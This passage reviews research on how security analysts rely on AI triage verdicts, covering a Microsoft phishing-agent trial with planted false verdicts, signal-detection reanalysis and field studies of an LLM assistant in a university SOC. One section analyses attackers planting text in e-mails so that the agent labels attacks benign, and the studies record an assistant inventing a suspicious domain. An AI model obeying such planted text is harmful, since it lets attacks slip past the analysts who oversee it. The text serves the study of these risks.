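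The 31% figure probably understates what the analysts understood. They had about five minutes per case and little practice in writing such explanations. The standard was also strict, and analysts got no credit for repeating the alert's name or writing that everything was normal. Three researchers judged the answers and initially agreed on 82% of them.

Analysts may not be able to say reliably afterwards why they agreed with a machine. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots in simulated flights with automation failures, and found that the pilots were likely to remember seeing expected signals that had not been there. An analyst who accepted a false dismissal might also sincerely but wrongly remember checking the device record.

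### Time pressure, fatigue and experience

Most of the analysts in Moosmann's study said they had too little time, and some fixed on the first clue they saw. Moosmann and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, in which four analysts thought aloud and took a median of ten minutes per alert. They got 36 of 40 verdicts right, or 90%, compared with 83% in Moosmann's hurried exercise, but the two studies used different alerts and analysts. One of Moosmann's weakest participants had time to spare, finishing in 18 of the 30 minutes, and was highly confident, but had not looked at details such as addresses and domains.

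A heavy workload can make people rely heavily on automation that they know is unreliable, as operators with demanding tasks did in research by Wickens and Dixon, cited by Cooke. Busy analysts may therefore keep relying on an assistant even after being warned that it makes mistakes.

There is less evidence on fatigue than its reputation suggests. Layman and Roden's participants made decisions faster as the session went on, which could mean they were tired or learning. The two groups also reported similar workloads, although one took 40% longer. Their sessions lasted about an hour and Sandia's letter search about two hours, so neither study can show how an analyst behaves at the end of a night shift.

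Feeling accountable seems to reduce automation bias, but that feeling may be hard to create. In their study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

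Experience does not reliably protect analysts from accepting a wrong verdict. One of the weakest explanations in Moosmann's study came from a participant with more than ten years in IT, while another who had rated their own SOC skills as low gave several good ones. The three best performers had come from IT support, networking and software development. All three compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related events. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, in an experiment summarised by Layman and Roden, found that general expertise helped people detect attacks, but that knowing the particular network did more to improve the accuracy of their decisions. An experienced analyst who has just joined a company may therefore struggle to challenge an assistant that describes unfamiliar traffic as routine.

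## Experiments that give analysts wrong AI verdicts

To measure how often analysts accept a wrong AI verdict, researchers have to show them one. They also need a comparison group that judges the same evidence without the verdict, because some analysts would make the mistake anyway. The best experiment of this kind with professional analysts is a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested the agent that Microsoft sells for sorting e-mails that employees report as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which has a financial interest in the trial's claims about the agent's benefits.

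### The Microsoft phishing trial

The trial had 167 external security analysts. Each judged 25 real e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported. For each one, the analyst could open a folder containing a screenshot, the text of the message, a list of its links and pictures of the pages they led to. The analyst then had to choose "malicious" or "not malicious" and could not go back. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

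- **Control** (52 analysts) saw the e-mails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on each e-mail and could read a short explanation of it. The five e-mails that the agent called malicious came first.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) saw the e-mails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts and without knowing that an agent had sorted them.

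The e-mails came from a random sample of 93, of which experts judged 11 to be malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to invent the wrong verdicts. To create a false benign verdict, he took a malicious e-mail, reversed the agent's verdict and attached an explanation suited to a harmless e-mail of the same kind. For example, he gave an attack that imitated Microsoft 365 the agent's explanation for a harmless Microsoft 365 message. He made ten false benign verdicts and five false malicious ones in this way, and checked that no detail in the explanations obviously contradicted the e-mails.

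Every analyst's queue contained one attack with a false benign verdict and one harmless e-mail with a false malicious verdict. The other four attacks and 19 harmless e-mails had correct verdicts. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign verdicts were correct, which matched their queues exactly (four out of five and 19 out of 20).

| E-mail and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control |
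|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly labelled malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correctly labelled benign | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Attack, wrongly labelled benign | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The bottom row shows that analysts accepted 46% of false dismissals. The control group, which never saw the verdicts, missed 17% of the same attacks, so the false verdict seems to have added 29 percentage points. Each analyst saw only one such e-mail, so the comparison rests on about 26 misses among 56 people and nine among 52. The difference is too large to be chance, but by a standard calculation its true size could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

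False malicious verdicts did not significantly change analysts' judgements. Bono concludes that the analysts were not "rubber-stamping" these verdicts, but the trial was too small to establish that. Each analyst saw only one such e-mail, so the six-point gap is compatible with a true effect of 25 points or with a small effect in the opposite direction. The control group called 48% of these e-mails malicious, compared with 35% of the other harmless ones, so the five e-mails Bono used may have looked more suspicious than most.

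Some of the 29-point effect may come from the order of the e-mails. In the Aware group, the wrongly dismissed attack always came among the last 20 e-mails, after the analyst had dealt with the obvious attacks, whereas in the control group it could come anywhere. People may pay less attention later in a session, or expect fewer attacks after a long run of harmless messages. The Blind group's miss rate for these attacks could settle this, because that group saw the e-mails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts. Bono does not report that rate.

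The false verdicts also differed from an agent's real mistakes. Bono attached them to attacks that the agent had recognised, and the control group caught 83% of these, about the same share as for the other attacks. An agent's real mistakes are probably more often on e-mails that people also find hard to judge. An analyst would then have less evidence to overrule the verdict, and might accept it more than 46% of the time.

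### What the analysts gained

Bono's headline result, that analysts with the agent find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, is calculated for an arrangement that the trial did not run, in which the agent closes the e-mails it judges benign and analysts read only the rest. The calculation uses the Aware group's speed and accuracy on the e-mails labelled malicious, and assumes that 12% of reported e-mails are attacks and that the agent never makes a mistake. If 20% are attacks, and the agent catches 80% of them and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, the factor falls to 3.1. In both cases, 83% of the gain comes from not reading the e-mails that the agent dismissed, and the rest comes from its verdicts and explanations.

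The gains in accuracy depend on the same assumptions. With a perfect agent, the share of attacks that analysts catch rises from 79% to 88%, and the share of their "malicious" answers that are correct rises from 42% to 100%. With the less accurate agent, 88% of "malicious" answers are correct, but analysts catch 70% of the attacks. The fall from 79% to 70% was not statistically significant after Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience.

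The analysts' results when they read every e-mail are a fairer test of the agent as an assistant. From the table above, an average analyst in the Aware group would catch 4.1 of the five attacks, the same as in the control group, but would raise 3.2 false alarms on the 20 harmless e-mails, compared with 7.1 in the control group. Even with its planted mistakes, the agent therefore more than halved the false alarms without reducing the total number of attacks caught. The analysts missed more of the attacks it dismissed, but seem to have caught slightly more of those it flagged.

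The Aware group also spent more time on malicious e-mails, 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match the totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) Bono takes this as a sign that the analysts used the agent to decide where to look more carefully. The order of the e-mails could also explain it, since most of the Aware group's malicious e-mails came at the start, when people were still learning the task. Total time did not differ significantly (50.5 minutes with the agent and 56.9 without).

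### How the false verdicts changed the analysts' judgement

Signal detection theory can help show whether the Aware analysts had stopped looking at the evidence, which would lower their sensitivity, or needed more evidence before contradicting the agent, which would raise their criterion. The calculation uses the 20 e-mails that the agent labelled benign. It requires the percentage of attacks that analysts called malicious (the hit rate) and the percentage of harmless e-mails that they called malicious (the false-alarm rate).

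Converted to standard deviations, the control group's 83% is 0.95 and its 35% is −0.39. Its sensitivity (d′) is the difference between these values, 1.34, and its criterion is half their sum with the sign reversed, −0.28. For the Aware group, 54% converts to 0.10 and 14% to −1.08, so d′ is 1.18 and the criterion is 0.49.

| E-mails labelled benign | Control | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 83% | 54% |
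| False alarms | 35% | 14% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Criterion | −0.28 | 0.49 |

This version of the criterion is measured from the point halfway between the curves for harmless e-mails and attacks, so at zero the analyst leans towards neither answer. The control group leaned towards "malicious", while the Aware group leaned towards "not malicious". Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of e-mail apart, changed much less. Its small drop could easily be chance, but there were too few false dismissals to rule out a drop of half a point or more.

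The false-alarm rate suggests that the analysts were still reading the e-mails. If the Aware group had accepted 35% of the benign verdicts at random, unread, and judged the rest as the control group did, hits would have fallen from 83% to 54%, as they did, but false alarms would have fallen only to about 23%. They fell to 14%, so the analysts were better than chance at choosing which verdicts to accept. The agent's explanations may have helped by pointing out real signs that an e-mail was harmless.

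Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, use the size of such shifts to measure how far people follow a machine. They call the shift after an all-clear "reliance" and the shift after an alarm "compliance". By their formulas, reliance in the Microsoft trial was 0.77 and compliance was 0.20, although they compare the same people with and without an aid, and Bono compared different groups. Attackers want wrong benign verdicts, and the agent's benign verdicts apparently influenced the analysts more than its malicious verdicts did.

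### Whether this was bias

An analyst can accept a wrong verdict without being biased, so to tell whether the Aware group was biased, we need to know how much evidence its members should have required before overruling the agent.

Bono gave analysts four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless e-mail. Of every 100 e-mails labelled benign, 95 were harmless and five were attacks. Suppose one of these e-mails has a suspicious feature with a likelihood ratio of L, meaning the feature is L times as common in attacks as in harmless messages. The odds that the e-mail is an attack are 5 × L to 95. Calling it malicious earns more points on average only if 4 × 5 × L is greater than 95, so L must be more than 4.75.

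The analysts' actual threshold is the likelihood ratio at which they switched from one answer to the other. It equals e (about 2.72) raised to the product of their sensitivity and criterion. For the Aware group it was about 1.8, well below 4.75, so these analysts overruled the agent on much weaker evidence than the points justified.

The next table shows the average score on the 20 e-mails labelled benign. The ideal scorer has the same sensitivity as the Aware group but uses the threshold of 4.75.

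| Reader | Attacks caught | Harmless e-mails called malicious | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 83% | 35% | 15.7 |
| Aware group | 54% | 14% | 18.5 |
| Someone who accepts every benign verdict | 0% | 0% | 19.0 |
| Ideal scorer | 23% | 3% | 19.4 |

An analyst who maximised their score would miss 77% of the attacks that the agent wrongly dismissed. One who accepted every benign verdict without opening any e-mails would miss all of them and still outscore the average Aware analyst. By the trial's scoring, the analysts therefore relied on the agent too little, and an acceptance rate of 46% is not evidence of automation bias.

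This pattern is common in laboratory experiments. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* tested about 200 people in each of five conditions and found that they shifted their criteria in the right direction, but not far enough to earn the most. Bono's analysts may have done the same, or they may have brought habits to the trial from their jobs, where missing an attack matters more than losing four points.

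Bono paid the analysts by rank rather than directly for points, multiplying each analyst's speed ranking by their accuracy ranking. The top tenth received $85, and most of the others who made an honest effort received $35. Checking an e-mail carefully could therefore cost an analyst money even when it earned points. This was another reason to accept the agent's verdicts, so an analyst who cared only about the payment might have overruled the agent even less often than the ideal scorer.

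The trial also cannot show whether the analysts deferred to the agent because it was a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it had. Bono's analysts might have missed just as many attacks if a colleague had told them the e-mails were safe.

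### When a missed attack costs more

A four-to-one ratio understates how much worse a missed attack is than a needless escalation. The escalation takes some of an analyst's time, whereas a successful phishing e-mail can give an attacker an employee's password. Bono chose the points to reflect that misses are much more harmful, but does not claim that the true ratio is four to one.

If the agent's accuracy and the analysts' sensitivity stay the same, and clearing a harmless e-mail has a value of one, the threshold for overruling a benign verdict is 19 divided by the value of catching an attack.

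| Value of catching an attack | Likelihood ratio needed | Wrongly dismissed attacks caught | Harmless e-mails called malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.75 | 23% | 3% |
| 11 | 1.7 | 55% | 15% |
| 19 | 1 | 72% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 98% | 79% |

The Aware group's behaviour would have been about right if catching an attack were worth 11 times as much as clearing a harmless e-mail. At any higher ratio, the group accepted too many benign verdicts. The 46% figure can therefore indicate too much trust or too little, depending on this ratio, which few SOCs have tried to estimate.

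The bottom row also shows that telling analysts to be more suspicious has limits. At a ratio of 100 to one, they should call almost four-fifths of the harmless e-mails malicious, so the agent's benign verdicts would be of little use.

### When an attacker chooses the errors

Bono's description of the agent's accuracy was true because he controlled the mistakes. An attacker who can plant text in e-mails may be able to make such a description false. Suppose all five attacks in an analyst's queue contained text that caused the agent to label them benign. The queue would have 24 benign verdicts, of which 19 (79%) would be correct, but the analyst would still believe that 95% were.

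If the Aware group accepted these verdicts as often as the ones in the trial, an average analyst would catch 2.7 of the five attacks, down from 4.1, while an analyst without the agent would still catch about 4.1. The agent would go from helping analysts to hindering them, at least in catching attacks. With five attacks among the 24 e-mails, an ideal scorer who knew what had happened would lower the threshold from 4.75 to 0.95, even at four points to one, and catch 74% of the attacks, while one who did not know would keep the old threshold and catch 23%.

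These are calculations rather than measurements, because no analyst in the trial saw a verdict that an attacker had manipulated. The borrowed explanations were also fairly generic, whereas an attacker might be able to plant one that accounts for every suspicious detail in the e-mail.

A single manipulated e-mail among thousands of ordinary ones would hardly change the agent's average accuracy. But that average doesn't measure the agent's reliability on the manipulated e-mail, which it would label benign whatever else the e-mail contained. The analyst should ignore that verdict, but nothing on the screen distinguishes the manipulated e-mail from the others. Analysts who knew the agent's average accuracy exactly, and gave its verdicts the weight that accuracy justified, would be the easiest to exploit until someone noticed the manipulation.

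### Other experiments with security assistants

Most other experiments with security assistants were not designed to measure how people respond to wrong advice. The largest of them is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), an industry association's study of 148 security professionals. Participants investigated two escalated alerts for half an hour or more each, whereas Bono's participants made quick decisions. One alert concerned unauthorised access to files stored with Amazon, and the other concerned repeated failed logins to Microsoft's identity service. Participants used either ordinary tools or an AI product from Dropzone AI. Dropzone acknowledges on its page *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents* that it commissioned the study, while the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) says the company did not influence the study's content.

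The group with AI took 58 minutes instead of 105 on the first alert and 30 instead of 78 on the second. It was also more accurate, but published figures for the gain differ. Dropzone reports accuracy of 97% with AI and 68% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 63% on the second. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the same scores for the AI group but 86% and 81% for the group without it, which would make the gain on the second alert only four points. The figures may measure different things, since Dropzone AI's *Beyond the Hype* page describes the gain as accuracy "in identifying required actions".

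None of these accounts mentions a wrong verdict from the AI, planted or otherwise. Virtualization Review reports that both groups were about equally confident and takes this as a sign that the improvement did not come from over-reliance. Equal confidence does not show this, because if the product gave the right answer, someone who copied it without checking would also be fast, accurate and confident. The study is reasonable evidence that a good assistant helps on alerts it handles well, but it cannot show what happens on alerts it handles poorly.

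*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation from an AI assistant. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The study appeared online in January 2026, and Rajhans is an employee of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Changed their answer after reading it | Average time |
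|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar only | 65% | 12% | 18.4 seconds |
| Short written reason | 71% | 18% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 19% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional reason | 82% | 23% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasons led to the fastest decisions, and Rajhans reports that novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. This matters because language models easily produce fluent reasons. But Rajhans never states how often the assistant was wrong, so we cannot tell whether the better styles helped people to reject bad advice or only to accept good advice. Rajhans calls the 23% of changed answers "justified", although the measure counted every change, including any from a right answer to a wrong one. The study also had no group without AI. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that there is little evidence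 on how trust signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate, particularly where one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, report that people who used language models did worse on some harder tasks. They compared two focus groups of master's students, one of 11 who worked unaided and one of ten who could use any language model. The group with models did better on most questions. For example, 88% of them correctly identified a legitimate e-mail, compared with 18% of the unaided group. On one hard question, the right answer was to share threat intelligence with other organisations, but several students in the group with models chose other answers, such as automated response.

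Pekaric and colleagues take this as a sign that models can mislead users, and warn that fluent answers can hide a lack of understanding. That is plausible, but they planted no wrong advice and do not report what the models told the students on that question. Some students also chose not to use a model for the harder tasks. A wrong answer might therefore have come from the model, from a misreading of its advice or from the student alone.

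The models made the students' answers more alike. When asked to match four defences to four threats, all the students with models paired spare systems and backups with ransomware, and decoys with long-running attacks by skilled groups. Only 55% of the unaided group chose each of these pairs. In a SOC, a second opinion is less useful if both analysts have asked the same model the same question.

### What happened when models gave wrong advice

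Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, recorded what the model told people. They gave 34 people a phishing task and 24 people an intrusion-detection task. None were professional analysts. Everyone worked both alone and with a language model, Llama 2 for the e-mails and GPT-4 for the network records. The researchers did not plant mistakes, but Llama 2 gave the wrong answer in 9% of its responses and GPT-4 in 13%.

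Participants gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one in three phishing cases and five intrusion cases. More often, in 14 cases on each task, they corrected their own mistake by following the model. They ignored correct advice in eight phishing cases and six intrusion cases. Participants caught 59% of intrusions alone and 75% with the model's help, although some of the improvement may be due to practice, because everyone did the intrusion task alone first.

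These counts do not give an acceptance rate, because Tariq and colleagues do not say how often someone with a correct answer received wrong advice. For the intrusion task, the number must be small, because GPT-4 was wrong in only about six of the 48 sessions (13 per cent). If the counts cover the same sessions, people abandoned a correct answer in most of those six. Six sessions are far too few for a reliable rate, but the result is no more reassuring than Bono's.

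In the phishing task, the odds that participants would follow the model's advice were almost five times higher when it gave a definite answer, such as "This is a phishing email", than when it gave a more hesitant one. People responded to the model's apparent certainty whether or not it was right. An attacker who influences an assistant's verdict would therefore benefit from making it sound certain.

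Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, found a similar effect of assertive wording in a simulated SOC, and they did include deliberately misleading recommendations. They report that people who saw a misleading recommendation early kept checking and overruling the system long afterwards, even when it was right. Those who began with a series of correct recommendations came to accept later ones almost automatically. If this holds in practice, an assistant that performs well in its first weeks may leave analysts poorly prepared for its later mistakes.

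The paper does not report the number of participants or how often they accepted wrong recommendations. It also says that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is unclear how only some participants could have seen an early mistake. The study offers a useful hypothesis about how trust develops, but it cannot confirm or correct Microsoft's 46% figure.

Radiology has a closer parallel. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

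The equivalent figures in the Microsoft trial are 88% for attacks that the agent correctly labelled malicious and 54% for attacks it wrongly labelled benign. This 34-point drop is close to the 37-point drop among experienced radiologists, although the radiologists rated mammograms on a scale and participants in the Microsoft trial chose between two answers.

Experience gave the radiologists some protection, but it is unknown whether it would protect security analysts. Bono's analysts had between less than one year and more than three years of experience. The least experienced caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks, perhaps because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported e-mails. Bono does not report how responses to false verdicts varied with experience. In August 2026, Thurner and colleagues still listed a comparison of junior and senior analysts, with and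 without a language model and under time pressure, as future work.

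## What analysts keep, change and check in working SOCs

In a working SOC, unlike in an experiment, nobody knows in advance which verdicts are wrong, so field studies can only record what analysts do with a model's output. The most detailed record is in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, in which Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a university SOC and compared its draft reports with those analysts filed.

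### An assistant in a university SOC

Two doctoral students worked as Tier 1 analysts in the SOC for about 14 months. Most of their colleagues were students working 10 to 20 hours a week. The researchers saw that analysts spent much of each shift looking up values and copying them between threat-intelligence services, the SIEM and the systems that identify a device and its owner. They spent only a small part of the time deciding whether an alert mattered.

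The assistant automated the lookups and drafted the report but left the decision to the analyst. It ran on the SOC's own hardware, mostly using GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small model that anyone can download. It could read the SOC's records but not change them.

Between 29 April and 31 July 2026, six analysts used the assistant on 108 tickets (the SOC's records of individual alerts). Three of them handled 100 of the tickets. For each ticket, the assistant drafted a verdict, the evidence and a recommended action. The analyst then filed a closing report, which could reuse any part of the draft. The researchers gave access only to analysts the SOC's managers considered experienced, because they would be more likely to notice mistakes.

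Banstola and colleagues measured how much of each draft survived by comparing its wording with that of the report the analyst filed. The median score was 96.7% and the mean was 85.5%. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scored about 50%, because it described the same incident with the same names and addresses. Analysts filed 35 drafts almost word for word, used part of 63 and discarded 10. By comparison, Google's analysts corrected facts in most of the summaries they edited, but an older model wrote those summaries and the task was different.

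Reuse depended partly on presentation. Analysts could rewrite the assistant's instructions for investigating and laying out its report. Median reuse was 98% for drafts made with an analyst's own instructions and 70% for those made with the original ones. The researchers also added a version that changed only the report's layout, and median reuse of its drafts was 94%. Differences among analysts and among tickets may explain part of the gap. A new layout does not make an investigation more accurate, so high reuse is poor evidence that analysts had checked the draft.

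### What the screenshots proved

At first the assistant reported the results of its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. They used the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks. On 28 May the researchers added screenshots of the pages used in the lookups, because analysts already included such screenshots in their own reports. Analysts kept at least some of the screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets. In the last four weeks of the records, they used the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

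The study has only three tickets from before the change, so it cannot show how much the screenshots affected reuse. A screenshot does prove that a lookup took place and what the page displayed, because the model can invent a description of a lookup but cannot produce the image. Analysts still need to judge whether the lookup was relevant and whether the assistant searched everywhere it should have.

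One of the assistant's errors illustrates the difference. A Windows computer had contacted a public service that tells visitors their own internet address. Some password-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert linked, as background, to a page about one such program on VirusTotal, a site that collects security products' verdicts on files and addresses. The assistant looked up the program and reported it as present on the computer, even though it had written in its own draft that no matching activity had been found there. Even a genuine screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have proved nothing about this computer. Likewise, a genuine screenshot of a log can contain text that an attacker planted in the log.

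### Which verdicts analysts changed

Analysts used at least part of the draft's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. The following breakdown is derived from the counts in the paper.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst: benign | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

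When the assistant called a ticket benign, analysts always closed it as benign. They lowered the severity of 34 of the assistant's verdicts and raised the severity of two. In all seven outright conflicts, they changed the verdict from malicious to benign.

Analysts treated the recommended actions in a similar way. On 34 tickets, they deleted a recommendation, such as isolating a computer or blocking an address, and reported that no action was needed. In two of these cases, someone had already dealt with the problem. The researchers found no case of an analyst adding an action that the assistant had not recommended.

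Attacks are rare, so most of these changes were probably right. Of the 26 uncertain drafts that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which let people reach a program on a private network from the internet. The assistant detected an unusual connection but reached no firm verdict. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such tunnels for their own projects, but none of the assistant's tools could provide that information.

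That knowledge makes an attack unlikely but does not rule one out. The paper reproduces one of these alerts, which warns that an attack group called BlueAlpha uses the same kind of tunnel to control malware. An attacker who used such a tunnel at the university would set off an alert that analysts were used to closing. To tell an attack from harmless use, an analyst would need evidence about the particular computer, for example from its owner.

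On the 26 tickets, the closing reports also left out the assistant's doubts. This is reasonable if the analyst had resolved them, but Banstola and colleagues do not report how often the analyst wrote down the fact that did so. If that fact is missing, a colleague who reads the report later sees a firm benign verdict and no sign that the evidence was incomplete. The researchers have proposed a future feature in which a model learns from old tickets, and the same problem could arise there.

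Most of the seven conflicts were matters of judgement. One was the mistake about password-stealing malware. In four others, a firewall had already blocked traffic from a large cloud provider. The assistant gave more weight to the traffic's resemblance to known malware, and the analysts to the block and the sender's clean reputation. Either view is defensible, although a blocked connection from outside is usually less worrying than one that a computer inside the network tried to make.

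### The fabricated domain

On one tunnel ticket, the assistant listed a made-up domain as suspicious. The domain had the right format, but it was not in the alert or any lookup result, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the error only by asking where the domain had come from.

Banstola and colleagues cite this as evidence that analysts stayed vigilant. They add that analysts did not trust the reports until they could see screenshots, and that they changed verdicts and recommendations they disagreed with.

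One discovery is weak evidence for that view. Across all 108 tickets, the researchers recorded only one message in which an analyst asked the assistant to explain its method or source. On 91 tickets, analysts sent no messages after the opening request. They may have checked in other ways, since the interface showed every lookup and they added their own screenshots to 51 reports. But the researchers counted no other fabrication, so the study offers almost no information about how often analysts would catch one.

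The changed verdicts are better evidence that analysts used their own judgement, but nearly all of them corrected what the analyst took to be a false alarm or an unnecessary doubt. The study documents no case of an analyst catching a false dismissal. Either all 38 benign drafts were correct, or analysts accepted at least one that was wrong.

The study had no independent check on which verdicts were right. The two researchers agreed on 99% of their coding decisions, but those decisions recorded only what analysts had done with the drafts. The analysts' own verdicts can't serve as an independent check because the analysts had read the drafts first. In the Microsoft trial, by contrast, Bono knew which verdicts were wrong and found that analysts missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had dismissed, compared with 17% without its advice.

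Analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant, and may have avoided those it was likely to get wrong. Even if they overruled one benign draft in 20 on average, there would be about a one-in-seven chance that they overruled none of 38. The university's result could therefore reflect either careful checking or routine acceptance. The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to work some of the tickets again, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

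Management had not formally approved the assistant, so analysts used it at their own risk, which may also have made them more cautious. Banstola and colleagues note that trust might change if a SOC officially adopted such a tool.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes an earlier test of the assistant in which a person also corrected a false alarm. The researchers who built the assistant tried it on eight real tickets. One alert warned of an SQL injection that used the database function REVERSE. The assistant accepted the warning, noted that some security products had flagged the sender, and recommended isolating the web server. The researcher acting as analyst told it to check the traffic. The request turned out to be for an image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

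In that case the recommendation gave the analyst a reason to look again, because isolating a web server disrupts other people's work. A draft that labels an alert benign recommends no action, so an analyst with a long queue has less reason to question it.

Saving time could make careful checking easier. One of the two most frequent users at the university closed tickets in a median of 9.9 minutes, and had estimated 10 to 20 minutes for the same work by hand. The other had a median of 7.6 minutes and an estimate of about 15. One of them said the assistant left more time to examine tickets in depth. The researchers put the saving for the three main users at 30% to 50%, but this figure relies on the analysts' estimates, and the study did not measure how the analysts used the time they saved.

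### Asking for explanations instead of verdicts

Analysts use a model differently when it gives a verdict only when asked. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examines 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire typed into a GPT-4 chat window between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or the company's systems.

| Use | Share of questions |
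|---|---|
| Understanding, analysing or writing commands | 31% |
| Writing and editing text | 22% |
| Analysing code, scripts and search patterns | 11% |

Analysts asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4% of their questions. They did so in 3% of the 950 questions about commands, and all of these requests came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context so they could decide for themselves.

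The setting may explain part of the low share at eSentire. The model there could not look up alerts, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential information, so it often lacked the information it needed for a verdict. At the university, the assistant could search the logs, and it included a verdict in every draft whether or not the analyst wanted one. The low share therefore does not show that analysts will keep forming their own view once a tool gives them a verdict.

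A model can give a verdict even when an analyst asks only for an explanation. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose, pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended what to do next. Suppose an analyst investigating the Singapore login asks about an unfamiliar command and the model describes it as routine maintenance. The analyst now has a reason to think the command is not malicious, without having asked whether it is. Counting only explicit requests for verdicts misses this influence on the analyst's judgement.

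The study also has no data on whether the model's answers were right or what analysts did with them. Most conversations were short, and 75% of those with more than one question ended after two or three. One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months despite apparent errors. We know from these cases that some analysts noticed mistakes, but not how many went unnoticed.

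### Why practitioners expect over-reliance

The SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed were less confident that people would keep checking. The researchers chose five risks of using language models for them to rate: hallucination, bias, gradual loss of performance, leaks of confidential data, and over-reliance. The practitioners rated over-reliance highest in almost all of the 25 interviews, mainly because it could lead a SOC to miss an attack. These ratings are opinions about danger and do not measure how often over-reliance happens.

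The interviewees blamed people more than models. Thurner and colleagues group their explanations into seven human factors.

| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | People who know less about the subject trust suggestions more |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | Growing trust slowly turns into uncritical acceptance |
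| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept the output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Tired people have less energy for critical thought |
| Presentation | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Shared decisions | People feel less responsible when a machine takes part |

Experiments give some support to the last two factors, but the evidence on expertise is mixed, and there is little on fatigue.

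A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. The true number may be higher, because Thurner and colleagues warn that people may have overstated how thoroughly they check. One SOC manager predicted that people would find that a model works well in daily life and then at work, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip another. "Habits shift, and in the end, the LLM makes more and more decisions", the manager said. A study of a few months, like the university's, might end before such a change became visible.

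The interviewees also disagreed about who should use these tools. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, while others thought junior staff benefit most. If both are right, junior analysts benefit most from the tools but can't reliably spot their errors.

### Safeguards in principle and in practice

The interviewees recommended many safeguards that they did not use themselves. One was retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. Another was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on specialised data.

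| Safeguard | Support | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Raised in almost all interviews | One interviewee mentioned using it |
| Fine-tuning on security data | Widely proposed | Nobody had done it |
| Running models on the SOC's own machines | Almost all thought it would prevent leaks | 19 of 25 used commercial cloud models in their SOC |
| Rules on what staff may enter | Most favoured organisational measures | Staff at one company sent data to private e-mail accounts to use ChatGPT |
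| Human review of output | Most favoured it | Some described it as routine, but a few admitted skipping checks |

Cost and limited expertise partly explain the gap. Interviewees said their SOCs lacked the data and skills for fine-tuning. Human review needs neither, but analysts must spend time on every alert, and the model was meant to save that time.

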